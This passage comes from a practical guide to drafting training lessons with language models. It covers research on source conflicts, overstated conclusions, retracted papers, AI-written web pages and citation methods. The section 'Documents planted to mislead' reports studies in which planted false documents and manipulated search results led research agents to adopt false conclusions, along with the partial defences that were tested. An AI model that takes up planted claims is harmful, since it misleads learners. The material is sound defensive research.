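Merging adds the problem of what to do when sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check each claim against each document separately instead of pooling the documents. A model labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow from the labels, and lower is better for both:

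ConflictScore-Count = claims in conflict ÷ all claims

ConflictScore-Ratio = the average, across all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

The sentence about training videos is in conflict, with a ratio of 2/3. If it were instead "One of three studies found fewer injuries after a training video", every study would support at least part of it, and the conflict would disappear. In the researchers' example, a pooled test gives a perfect score to an answer with six claims, even though some sources contradict four of them.

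The labeling is fairly reliable. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, the method was correct in 93% of 2,293 tests of whether a conflict existed. Its results for whole reports are harder to interpret. The researchers gave three models conflicting web pages on 100 contested topics and asked for a three-paragraph report on each. Between 50 and 56% of the claims were in conflict. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement changed each model's score by less than two percentage points, and in one case made it worse.

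If a report sets out one side's view and then the other's, the method may split the passage into two claims, each of which some document contradicts. A balanced passage can then score as badly as a one-sided one, so the results don't show that half of each report was misleading. The researchers suspect that this scoring problem is why their most detailed prompt, which asked for attribution, did no better than a simpler one.

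Pointing out specific conflicts to a model had a clearer benefit. Liu and colleagues tested four models on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The models answered using ten retrieved documents, then reconsidered after seeing where the documents disagreed. Accuracy rose by one to four percentage points, to about one to two points higher than with a prompt that only encouraged attention to the evidence.

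The feedback sometimes made correct answers wrong. One model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it, then changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents described chewing as illegal. The method gives every document equal weight, so a widely repeated mistake can override a correct source.

Medicine allows a stricter comparison because experts have already weighed many of the same studies in systematic reviews. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and Sun (2025) gave models the studies behind 100 reviews. The models, which are now dated, were overconfident and did not discount low-quality findings as human experts do. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared agents with reviews from Cochrane, an organization that grades medical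 evidence. Some agents reported an uncertain result as a benefit or a harm, and many merged results for different outcomes and patient groups into one broad summary.

The agents also sometimes overstated how certain findings were and sometimes described well-supported findings as weak. A blanket instruction to hedge more could make the second error worse. A lesson has to match the strength of each finding, so it has to state a hoist's load limit without a "may".

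Even a faithful merge of sources can mislead if the published studies are a skewed sample. *Generics in science communication* (2026) notes that studies finding no effect often go unreported, and that models may not adjust for this when they summarize research.

### Scoring conclusions against all the evidence

A conclusion can be too strong even when no source contradicts it. As Singha Roy and colleagues point out, every cited document may support a claim that still leaves out conditions those same documents contain. Their method, SmoothScore, tests for this in four stages:

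1. *Extract the conclusions.* A model picks out the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, and copies each one with its hedges and conditions.
2. *Gather evidence on both sides.* For every conclusion, one search of each cited document looks for supporting passages. A second looks for anything that contradicts, limits or qualifies the conclusion.
3. *Group the evidence by aspect.* The model sorts the passages by the part of the conclusion they address, so that like is compared with like.
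4. *Score the conclusion.* A judge model, GPT-5, decides how much the wording would have to change to match the evidence.

| Score | Change needed | What happens to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | It stands as written |
| 2 | Add a caveat | It stays essentially the same |
| 3 | Revise the scope, comparison or certainty | Its direction survives, but a reader would take away something different |
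| 4 | Recast | It becomes much narrower, or explicitly mixed |
| 5 | Replace | It cannot survive |

For the claim about training videos, the first search would find the drop in injuries, and the second would find the two null results. If the study that found the drop covered only new staff, that limit would go under a separate aspect. The claim would probably score 4, since a faithful version would have to present the evidence as mixed.

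The judge has instructions not to decide by counting passages. The paper's main example is the claim that reinforcement learning, a training method, will become mainstream in building reasoning models. The searches found 61 supporting passages and 77 opposing ones, yet the claim scored only 2. The objections showed where the method works badly but didn't overturn the forecast.

SmoothScore searches only the documents a report cites, so a lesson that cites the favorable study and omits the other two could get a perfect score. A training department can avoid this by searching its whole source set, since it already has the files.

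### What the seven systems did

The researchers scored seven systems on 125 research questions from four benchmarks. They call a conclusion materially smoothed if it scores 3 or more and severely smoothed if it scores 4 or more. The ranges below cover the four benchmarks.

| System | Materially smoothed | Severely smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 25–27% | 1–3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 23–32% | 2–4% |
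| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 45–54% | 3–8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 46–60% | 5–9% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 59–68% | 7–13% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 55–73% | 12–23% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% | 22–35% |

These rates are shares of main conclusions, about six or seven per report, not of all sentences, so a report could state hundreds of details correctly and still have a high rate. But learners are most likely to remember the main conclusions.

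Three patterns recurred. In *unsupported composition*, a report combines separate findings into a conclusion that no source tested. One report claimed that using three efficiency techniques together "ensures" that very large AI models can run without long delays. This claim scored 3. Each technique had cut costs in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three together, and each can add delays.

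*Scope expansion* removes the conditions from a result. One report described a family of AI models as needing substantially fewer parameters and being less prone to overfitting (learning the training examples too closely). The sources showed that some image models in this family took less compute to train in particular comparisons. Many models in the family have at least as many parameters as competing models, and they can overfit more when data is scarce. The report's claim scored 4.

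*Premature closure* means presenting an open problem as solved. In one example, a report describes a way for institutions to train a shared model without pooling their data. It says the method "fundamentally resolves" the problem of differences in their data while "strictly preserving" privacy. The evidence showed that the method eases both problems, but performance still falls as the data diverge, and privacy attacks remain possible. The report's claim scored 5.

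Smoothing was also stronger when users asked which of two approaches was more promising or asked for an overview of a topic. Both kinds of request are common in teaching. A request to "explain why hoists are safer than lifting by hand" presupposes the answer, so a model that follows it may leave out exceptions.

### How far to trust the rates

Whether a caveat is important enough to change a conclusion is partly subjective. Two of the researchers independently scored 73 claims with the same rubric as the judge, without knowing which system had produced each claim. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 96% of the time. GPT-5 matched the first researcher about as well, at 56% and 93%.

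The disagreements greatly affect the headline rates, because those depend on whether a claim scores 2 or 3. Of the claims GPT-5 flagged as materially smoothed, the first annotator agreed on only 62%. If that held for every system, the rates on the largest benchmark would fall from 29% to about 18% for Luna and from 93% to about 58% for Gemini. These lower rates could be too low, since the annotator may also have flagged claims that GPT-5 passed.

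GPT-5's scores probably exaggerate the gap between systems too. On average, it gave Luna 1.71 where the annotator gave 1.96, and Gemini 3.04 where the annotator gave 2.71 (higher is worse). Other judge models were harsher toward all the systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave Luna an average of 2.88, above the annotator's average for Gemini. Still, the annotator and all three judge models ranked the three systems they scored in the same order, with Luna best and Gemini worst.

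So Gemini does seem to smooth conclusions more than Luna, but the estimate that it smooths nine in ten looks unreliable. Even after the correction, roughly one in five main conclusions from one of the best systems would mislead readers about the evidence.

### Reading the sources and following precise instructions

One likely cause is that the systems cited many pages they had never opened. On the largest benchmark, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of them. It worked mostly from search snippets whose median length was 585 characters, or perhaps 90 words, which leaves little room for a study's limitations. Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2% of its cited pages, but it may have read more than that figure suggests, because its search tool returns page content in encrypted form and the researchers could count only the pages it fetched in full.

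Opening the cited pages does not by itself prevent smoothing. QUEST visited 74% of the pages it cited on the same benchmark and still smoothed more than half its conclusions. In QUEST, a second model reads each page and passes on only the extracts relevant to a stated goal, so an agent looking for evidence of a benefit may never see the paragraph about exceptions.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested a remedy on 61 of the questions. They had Luna and Sonnet 5 write new reports under different conditions, some with the full text of the documents their first reports had cited and no web search. In some conditions, they also added calibration instructions, which told the model to:

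- state the setting in which a result was shown, and not generalize beyond it;
- report disagreements between sources openly;
- avoid combining separate findings into a stronger conclusion;
- avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly warrant it;
- acknowledge when the sources do not support a conclusion.

| Condition | Luna: materially smoothed | Sonnet 5: materially smoothed |
|---|---|---|
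| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The two measures worked much better together than separately, which makes sense because a model cannot include a condition it was never given, and it may still leave out one it was given unless prompted to include it.

The improved reports were 30 to 40% longer than the originals and had only about 10% fewer main conclusions, so they did not improve simply by avoiding conclusions. In one case, Luna recommended a set of safeguards for sharing medical data between hospitals, and its conclusion scored 3. When given the documents and instructions, it recommended the same safeguards but added that the documents did not show that these safeguards would eliminate the technical or legal barriers, and this version scored 1.

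One weakness of the experiment is that the instructions nearly match the judge's scoring criteria. The judge checks for claims that are too strong, so it might not penalize unnecessary hedging, an error the agents in the Cochrane comparison also made. Still, a reduction of more than half in both models is a large effect, and the remedy takes little effort for someone who already has the source files. The same judge scored every condition, so its general harshness matters less here than for the headline rates.

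These instructions name the specific things that tend to go missing, whereas the accuracy prompt that backfired for Peters and Chin-Yee told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The models and tasks were different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a lesson writer has good reason to prefer specific instructions.

It may also be possible to repair a finished text. In a separate test, the researchers gave Luna and Sonnet 5 their original reports and the evidence SmoothScore had gathered, and asked them to revise the reports. Scores on an expert checklist of report quality rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Supplying the full documents instead, which were five to ten times as long as the evidence, raised scores by 4.1 and 9.7 points.

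### A test against 102 known articles

All these scores depend on a model's reading of the evidence. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) instead had human experts judge the result in a field they knew well. The subject was the Spanish plume, a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. A 2025 review had identified 102 articles that use the term, of which 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing. The researchers withheld the review from the tools and used it as the answer key for each stage of the work.

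Five tools searched for articles that contain the exact phrase and together found 57. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42, ChatGPT's deep-research mode 40, Gemini Deep Research 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 15, and Claude's web interface 7. The tools did better on recent work, finding 78% of the articles from 2020 onward but 48% of those from 1995 to 2019.

Access explains much of the gap. When the researchers repeated the search with a university library login, Codex found 82 articles instead of 42, and Claude Code found 79 instead of 15. The login opened subscription articles and also got the agents past websites that had blocked them. Before the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 articles from the American Meteorological Society because the society's site refused its automated requests, even though the society makes its articles free after a year. A lesson drafted from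 an open web search may therefore reflect what a tool could reach more than what researchers have found, and its reader couldn't tell.

The researchers then asked Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM (which Google renamed Gemini Notebook in July 2026) to record how each of the 102 articles used the term. All three recognized the 18 articles that discussed it substantially. But Codex also classed 79% of the passing mentions as substantial discussion, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Nearly all the quotations they supplied were genuine, so checking the quotations would not have revealed these errors.

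An article that only mentions an idea in its introduction, citing earlier work, adds no new evidence for it. If a tool merging sources treats 50 such mentions as 50 discussions, a single old claim can look like the settled view of a field.

Each of the three tools next wrote a synthesis on ten themes. The prompt required a source and page for every claim, banned outside knowledge, and warned against describing anything as consensus unless the sources demonstrated it. Two storm experts, one of them the 2025 review's lead author, rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written which.

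When asked for areas of agreement, NotebookLM still reported "absolute consensus". The lead author found that all three tools gave unusually confident answers on this theme. Asking for agreement may have encouraged this, in the same way as asking which approach is more promising.

NotebookLM also used two direct quotations, and both had errors. One had the wrong page number. The other was credited to a 2024 article, with a page number that does not exist there. The article does not contain the quotation. It comes word for word from a referee's comment on the manuscript, so a reader would have taken the referee's remark for a published finding.

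Another error came from the literature. The 1968 article that first described the mechanism defines the plume as warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles describe it as moist, and one synthesis repeated this. Only an expert noticed the conflict with the original definition.

Despite these failures, the experts considered the syntheses largely accurate, with average accuracy ratings from 3.6 to 4.3. The second expert rated insight between 2.3 and 2.5 for every tool and called some of the writing "fine, but quite uninsightful". The lead author rated insight higher, at 3.2 for Codex, 3.4 for NotebookLM and 4.2 for Claude Code. The paper's summary that both experts found little insight is therefore somewhat stronger than their ratings support. The two experts gave identical ratings only 24% of the time and disagreed about which tool was best.

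Citing more sources did not mean better judgment. Claude Code cited all 18 substantial articles, but it cited 79 of the 102 articles overall. Codex cited only 27 and missed five of the substantial ones.

The last theme was what the field still needs to study. NotebookLM repeated four gaps that authors had already identified. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps by comparing articles, and several of these were close to the recommendations in the 2025 review. All three tools strayed into subjects broader than the plume.

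The study covers one topic, with one run per tool in July and August 2026, so it can't settle how these tools compare. It does suggest a plausible reason for the lack of insight. The prompt had many rules against unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation, which the researchers think led the tools to produce cautious answers. The better answers on future research fit that explanation, because that task required reasoning across the articles. A lesson prompt made up only of prohibitions may produce a similarly accurate but shallow text. Someone who wants learners to understand how the findings fit together needs to ask for that too, and to check those passages most closely, since that is where smoothing occurs.

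## Choosing, securing and recording the sources

Precise instructions and full documents make a lesson more faithful to its sources, but that only helps if the sources are sound. Before drafting starts, someone has to decide which sources the model may use, and then make sure the collection doesn't change unnoticed.

### Open web, library or locked set

An open web search lets the model find its own pages. A curated library limits it to a collection that somebody maintains, such as a university's journals or a hospital's guidelines. A locked set gives it a fixed list of exact files.

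| | Open web search | Curated library | Locked set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Widest, but misses material behind logins | Good within its subject | Only what someone put in |
| Currency | Can find this week's safety notice | Depends on who maintains it | Stops on the day of locking |
| Ease of checking | Hard, because pages and search results change | Moderate, because documents come and go | Easiest, because everyone checks the same files |

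The main weakness of the open web is the quality of the sources a search returns. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites. They scored 761,495 citations on whether the sentence matched the cited page and whether that type of page suited the subject. A personal blog, for example, might suit a cooking question but not a medical one. They found that 27.1% of the citations came from unsuitable types of source, and for most models the rate nearly doubled in subjects that affect people's health or money.

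A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for only 8.0% of its citations, but 42.3% distorted the page. For a Claude Haiku model, the figures were 30.1% and 12.3%. A training department that only compared citations with their pages would prefer the Haiku model and not learn how many of its sources were unsuitable. The suitability score is rough because it depends on the type of page. A doctor's careful blog can fail, and a weak journal article can pass.

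For most lessons, it makes sense to use the web and a library to find candidate sources, have a person choose among them, and then lock the chosen files. The business-school tutor that Shapiro and Lindemann describe has a separate collection for each course and never retrieves material from another course's. It gives priority to original lectures and readings over study aids generated from them, which may omit a condition or hedge from the original. If it finds no suitable evidence, it reports the gap.

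### Retracted and outdated documents

A locked set of sources may contain a paper that a journal later retracts. The downloaded copy does not change, so a lesson can match it perfectly and still teach a withdrawn finding.

A model's memory is a poor safeguard against using retracted articles. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. In 82 to 88% of cases, the models answered that the journal had not retracted the article, often explaining only that the text showed no sign of a retraction. They wrongly reported a retraction in only 28 of nearly 49,000 answers about sound articles. It is therefore worth following up when a model reports a retraction, but the lack of such a report is very weak evidence that an article still stands.

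Tools that can search do better, though not reliably. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article itself, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for eight articles. Three tools made for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) did so for none.

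The scoring was strict, the sample was small and the tools have since changed. Still, the result for the first two questions is worrying for anyone writing lessons, because people rarely ask about a retraction they don't suspect. Depending on the tool, between two and eight of the 15 retracted articles turned up without a warning. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a similar test, in which 21 chatbots did not reliably identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 publications and gave different results for the same prompts.

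Uploading a paper can make an AI tool less likely to catch a retraction. The blogger aarontay tested this with 2025 models in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, uploading a retracted paper to several tools, including NotebookLM. The tools summarized it without a warning, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. Deep-research tools that searched the open web did find the retraction.

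A training department can check for retracted papers without using a model. Most papers have a DOI, a permanent identifier that anyone can look up in Retraction Watch's free database. The department should do this before it locks the set of sources and again before it releases the lesson.

Manuals and handbooks have no comparable database, and an old hoist manual doesn't show that a newer one exists. *SourceBench*, a test of the web pages that AI systems cite, includes freshness among its eight measures of quality (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026). But a manual from 2019 may still be current and one from last year may have been replaced, so someone has to ask the manufacturer which version is current.

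### Pages written by models, and comments

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, about 24% of the web pages crawlers can reach contained text that a model had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected, and it was lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones.

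AI search engines cite AI-generated pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of these engines. Among the cited sources it could read, a detector classed about 16% as AI-generated, ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, because the detector missed about 31% of the articles in a trial on sites known for AI-generated content.

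A page written by a model can be accurate but may add no independent evidence. If five pages advise checking a sling every 14 days and four of them took that figure from the fifth, the lesson has only one source for it.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) simulated how this could narrow what models write. They had a model answer a question from web pages, turned its answers into articles, supplied those articles as sources, and repeated the process. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. The simulations probably exaggerate the effect, because they included no new articles from anyone else. They also covered only open-ended questions, such as who the best streamers are, and not questions with one correct answer.

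Accurate answers may hide the fact that a system is retrieving mostly AI-written sources. In an experiment in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026), when 67% of the available pages were AI-written, more than 80% of what the system retrieved was AI-written, yet its answers stayed about as accurate. The best protection is to trace an important claim back to the document that first established it and include that document in the set.

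Comments are another weak kind of evidence. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that for many common topics, including medical ones, reports kept relying on the same user-written pages from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. Removing this material blocked manipulation but made the reports worse. A carer's post about a slipping strap is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show how often straps slip. Scholarly files can contain comments too, such as the referee's remark that NotebookLM credited to a published article.

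### Documents planted to mislead

People may also write false documents hoping that a model will use them. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the possible damage without putting anything on the public web. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion, generated documents supporting it, and added some of them to the material that research agents could retrieve. They tested two open-source systems with three models each. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own.

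None of the reports reached the false conclusion when there were no planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did when there was one. Adding more made little difference, with rates of 61.0% for three documents and 58.3% for five.

Timing mattered much more. The rate was 40.5% when the documents were present before research began and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final writing. Further reading probably gives an agent some chance to displace a false claim, but an agent that receives a document late does no further reading. This is a good reason to lock the set of sources before drafting and to be wary of files added late.

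The researchers also tested Gemini Deep Research, supplying the documents as local files and leaving its web search on. A training department does something similar when it uploads its own material. One document misled 27% of the reports, and three misled 54%.

These rates apply only when a planted document is already within reach, so they don't show how often ordinary reports go wrong. They also depend on the task. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, tested whether manipulated search results could get 13 models to recommend a particular product or service. The success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. The rate for DeepSeek-V4 Pro was 9.1%, but in the other study it adopted 60 to 65% of the false conclusions when there were three planted documents. A false research finding may have no real alternatives to compete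 with, unlike a false product recommendation.

Defences helped only partly. In one of the open-source systems, without a defence, 60–76% of reports were misled, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues told the agent to treat what it retrieved as unverified until other evidence backed it up, which lowered the range to 37–57%. Having a second agent check the finished report instead gave 20–58%, and using both defences gave 15–62%. The second agent searched the same contaminated material, so it could find the false documents again and accept them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a warning prompt also reduced the problem without removing it.

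Checking documents before they enter the set looks more promising. In separate checks with web search, the three models in the open-source systems had each classed every planted document as misleading. So a model can flag a bad document in a separate check and still treat it as true while writing a report. The checks don't show that models catch every falsehood, because the researchers kept only documents that the models had flagged. Getting files directly from the publisher or manufacturer also removes many chances for a false one to get in.

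### Finding what the set lacks

A small, carefully chosen set of sources may leave out a topic the lesson has to teach. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a test of a university tutoring system. A model wrote two questions for each learning objective in three courses, 660 in total, whether or not the course files covered the objective. The researchers then scored each answer for faithfulness, meaning the share of its claims that the retrieved passages supported. The average was 0.69 for machine learning, 0.61 for data structures and 0.50 for psychology.

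If the files don't cover an objective, even a correct answer from the model's training lowers the score, because no passage supports it. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the decline came from such gaps. Another likely cause is that they had written and tuned the tutor's prompt for the machine-learning course.

They suggest using the low scores to find missing material, but they haven't tested the idea. Suppose the care-home lesson has to teach staff how to lower a resident if the hoist loses power, and none of the 12 sources covers this. The model makes five sensible claims about it, but the sources support none of them, so the topic scores 0. The sources support all five claims about load limits, so that topic scores 1. The average of 0.5 suggests a mediocre lesson, while the separate scores show that the missing material is about lowering a resident without power.

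A training department could look for gaps this way:

1. Write two or three questions for each objective without consulting the documents.
2. Have the model answer them from the locked set, and score each objective separately.
3. Search the files by hand wherever the score is low. If the passage exists, the fault lies in retrieval or writing. If it doesn't, add a source or drop the objective.

It also helps to test the model on some questions written from the documents. If it does well on those but badly on questions about the objectives, missing source material is the more likely explanation.

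### The source register

A source register has one row for each document. The row below, for the invented hoist manual, is shown vertically to leave room to explain each field.

| Field | Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | SRC-01 | Citations can refer to it permanently |
| Title and type | Hoist user manual; manufacturer's instructions | Separates manuals from studies, brochures and comments |
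| Version | Revision 3 | Distinguishes it from later manuals |
| Date | Issued 14 May 2024; downloaded 1 December 2026 | Shows its age and when the home got it |
| File hash | SHA-256, 7c1e…a94f (shortened) | Reveals any change to the file |
| Status | Current; manufacturer confirmed 2 December 2026 | Flags retracted or superseded documents |
| Passages used | p. 12, load limit; p. 18, use by one carer; p. 31, sling checks | Shows what to revisit if the source changes |
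| Approved by | M. Evans, moving and handling lead, 3 December 2026 | Names the person responsible |

A file hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character gives a different code, so two people can compare codes to confirm that they have the same file. A matching hash doesn't prove that the contents are right, or that software read them correctly. If software misreads 150 kg in a scanned table as 160 kg, the file's hash stays the same. Shapiro and Lindemann keep hashes, fixed identifiers for passages and a receipt for each file that enters the system, but also recommend a separate check of numbers in scanned tables.

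When the manufacturer issues revision 4 with a limit of 120 kg, the home should mark this row as superseded and add a new one. It shouldn't overwrite the old row, because earlier copies of the lesson still cite it. The editor can see from the list of passages that the load limit is the first thing to revisit.

If the model searched the web, the register should include every page it retrieved, not only those it cited. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims had support in search results that the answer never cited. A register copied from the reference list would miss those pages. (A log of what the model did at each step is a separate record.)

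The approval field matters because someone has to decide which sources count as authoritative. In *TEAS*, Syed (2026) proposes that educational systems trace their content to sources such as textbooks and documents an institution has approved, but does not say how to choose them. Syed runs the company whose tool the paper evaluates.

### When two sources disagree

The hoist's load limit is 250 kg in the staff handbook and 150 kg in the manual. A model told only to be faithful could cite either one. The editor should first check that both documents refer to the same hoist and the same sling, since this resolves many apparent conflicts.

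If the conflict is real, someone has to decide which source deserves more weight. The experts in *GroundWork* (2026) considered authority, recency, method and context, and their criteria differed by field. One said they ask about the source of legal evidence "every single time".

The manual should prevail over the handbook on the load limit, even if the handbook is newer, because the manufacturer sets the limit and the handbook only repeats it. Averaging the two figures to get 200 kg would be dangerous. The home should correct the handbook and record in the handbook's register row that the lesson must not use it for load limits.

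The editor should also write down the reason for the choice. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) applies a similar standard to search agents. An agent passes if it names the source it prefers and gives a principled reason, for example that a regulator's approval letter is more authoritative and more recent than a blog post. It fails if it reaches a confident conclusion from weak sources when it has found no authoritative one.

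The three injury studies disagree about the training video, and none is out of date or obviously wrong. Removing the two that found no change would give the model a false consensus to work from. The editor should keep all three, note the conflict in the register, and tell the model exactly where the studies differ. A general request for balance is likely to be less effective, as it was in the *ConflictScore* experiments.

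## Drafting with citations

Once the model has a locked set of sources and a note of where they disagree, it can start drafting. It can cite a source for each claim as it writes, or a system can add the citations afterward.

### Citing while writing or afterward

A model that cites while it writes chooses each citation before the rest of the draft exists, whereas a system that cites afterward can use the whole draft when it searches for evidence for each sentence. But the draft may already contain errors, and *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that they can survive if the system wrongly accepts them as supported.

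Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, using four methods of each kind. They scored citations against each dataset's list of correct ones. *Citation correctness* is the F1 score of precision and recall, and *coverage* is the share of the correct citations that appear in the response. The fairest comparison is between the two methods that used ordinary retrieval:

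| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterward | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
| FEVER (factual claims) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing afterward gave higher coverage than citing while writing on all four datasets and lower correctness on three, though the differences on REASONS were tiny. With more elaborate methods, the trade-off on FEVER was larger: citing while writing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, while citing afterward reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. On ALCE, however, the elaborate method that cited afterward scored about twice as high on both measures as the one that cited while writing.

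The researchers recommend adding citations after drafting for high-stakes work and citing while writing when precision matters most. The evidence is fairly weak. The paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same words, yet one method scored 88% on recall and 27% on coverage for the same dataset. On ALCE, a bare prompt with no retrieval scored 88% for correctness, more than double the best retrieval method, while the same approach scored 4% on LongBench-Cite. That gap looks like a fault in the setup, and the ALCE result conflicts with the paper's conclusion that retrieval matters most.

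Two library staff also rated the outputs. They found every claim backed by its sources in 78% of responses with citations added afterward and 69% of the others. But on FEVER, the systems that cited afterward had an easier task, because they received a finished statement and only had to find a source for it. Nearly all the methods ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

A newer comparison also used small models. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, asked models to follow every claim with a document identifier and an exact quotation. They tried three ways of getting the quotation right:

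- *Prompting* relies on the model to follow the instruction.
- *Repair* lets the model write freely, then replaces a nearly correct quotation with the closest passage in the cited document.
- *Constrained decoding* limits the model, while it is quoting, to words that continue a passage in the source.

They also tested a system that wrote the answer first and then searched for evidence. The table gives scores out of 100 for finding the right document and, after the slash, the right passage. The first three rows are for Qwen3-8B. In the last row, Gemma 3 12B wrote the answers.

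| Method | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 34 / 13 | 58 / 6 | 56 / 6 |
| Repair | 81 / 62 | 49 / 24 | 54 / 28 |
| Constrained decoding | 75 / 55 | 43 / 17 | 66 / 27 |
| Search after writing | 94 / 75 | 47 / 17 | 83 / 33 |

Searching afterward did best on two datasets but not on BioASQ, the biomedical one. ASQA's questions came with fewer than two documents on average, which makes the high scores on it less impressive. Every method consistently found the right document more often than the right passage. On BioASQ, 82% of citations went to the first two of five documents, so a drafting system should probably work through a few sources at a time.

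Neither study tested a leading commercial model, so they don't show which approach works better with one. A training department can use both by having the model cite as it writes, then running a second search for evidence the model left out.

### When the answer is right but the evidence is incomplete

Suppose the care home's handbook lists the north wing's hoist as a Model A, and the manual gives the Model A's limit as 150 kg. The sentence "The north wing's hoist can lift 150 kg" needs citations to both documents. If the lesson cites only the manual, a reader can't confirm that the north wing's hoist is a Model A.

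In *Citation Failure in LLMs*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) define *citation failure* as giving a valid answer without citing all the evidence for it. They distinguish this from *response failure*, in which no combination of the sources supports the answer.

One benchmark isolates citation failure by using questions with known answers and known evidence. Each question comes with about 20 documents, most of them irrelevant. For the questions a model answers correctly, the benchmark measures what share of the necessary documents the model cited. This avoids using a judge model, which can be unreliable when evidence is complex.

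They ran 18 models, including these three:

| Model | Answer appears word for word in one document | Yes-or-no answer implied by one document | Chain of two to four facts | Two facts combined, or a time span worked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.6% | 99.9% | 80.5% | 91.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |

When one document was enough, even a small model nearly always cited it, including when the document didn't state the answer explicitly. When an answer depended on a chain of facts, GPT-5.2 still left out 13% of the necessary documents. Models most often cited the document containing the final answer and missed those earlier in the chain. In the hoist example, they would tend to cite the manual, where "150 kg" appears, and omit the handbook. Lessons often connect facts in this way, so even an entirely correct lesson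 can be hard to verify.

Buchmann and Gurevych reduced the problem by combining the model's own citations, a search of the documents, and the model's attention values, which are internal weights on parts of its input. Across six open models, the combination improved citation scores by at least 5% on average, in relative terms. In the test, the system received the number of documents to cite, which a real drafting tool would have to work out.

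Users of commercial models usually can't get the attention values, but they can run the search. The search worked best for the early links in a chain, because it used the question as well as the answer. A lesson writer could likewise search with both the learning objective and the finished sentence. Adding the results to the model's own citations is better than replacing those citations, since two of the stronger models cited better than the search did.

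### Drafting from a claim table

Another approach is to choose the evidence before writing. *LAQuer* (2025) describes a method called Attribute First, which selects passages from the sources, groups them by the sentence they will support, and writes each sentence from its group. A claim table does the same in a form an editor can check. Each row has a claim, the exact quotation that supports it, and the source and page.

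For the page column, *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) recommends recording both the page's position in the PDF and its printed number, because page 192 of the file may be page 170 of the book.

It also helps to record how the claim follows from the quotation. *GenProve* (2026) uses three labels: *quotation* for wording copied from the source, *compression* for a shortened version, and *inference* for something the source implies without stating it. An editor with limited time should start with the inferences.

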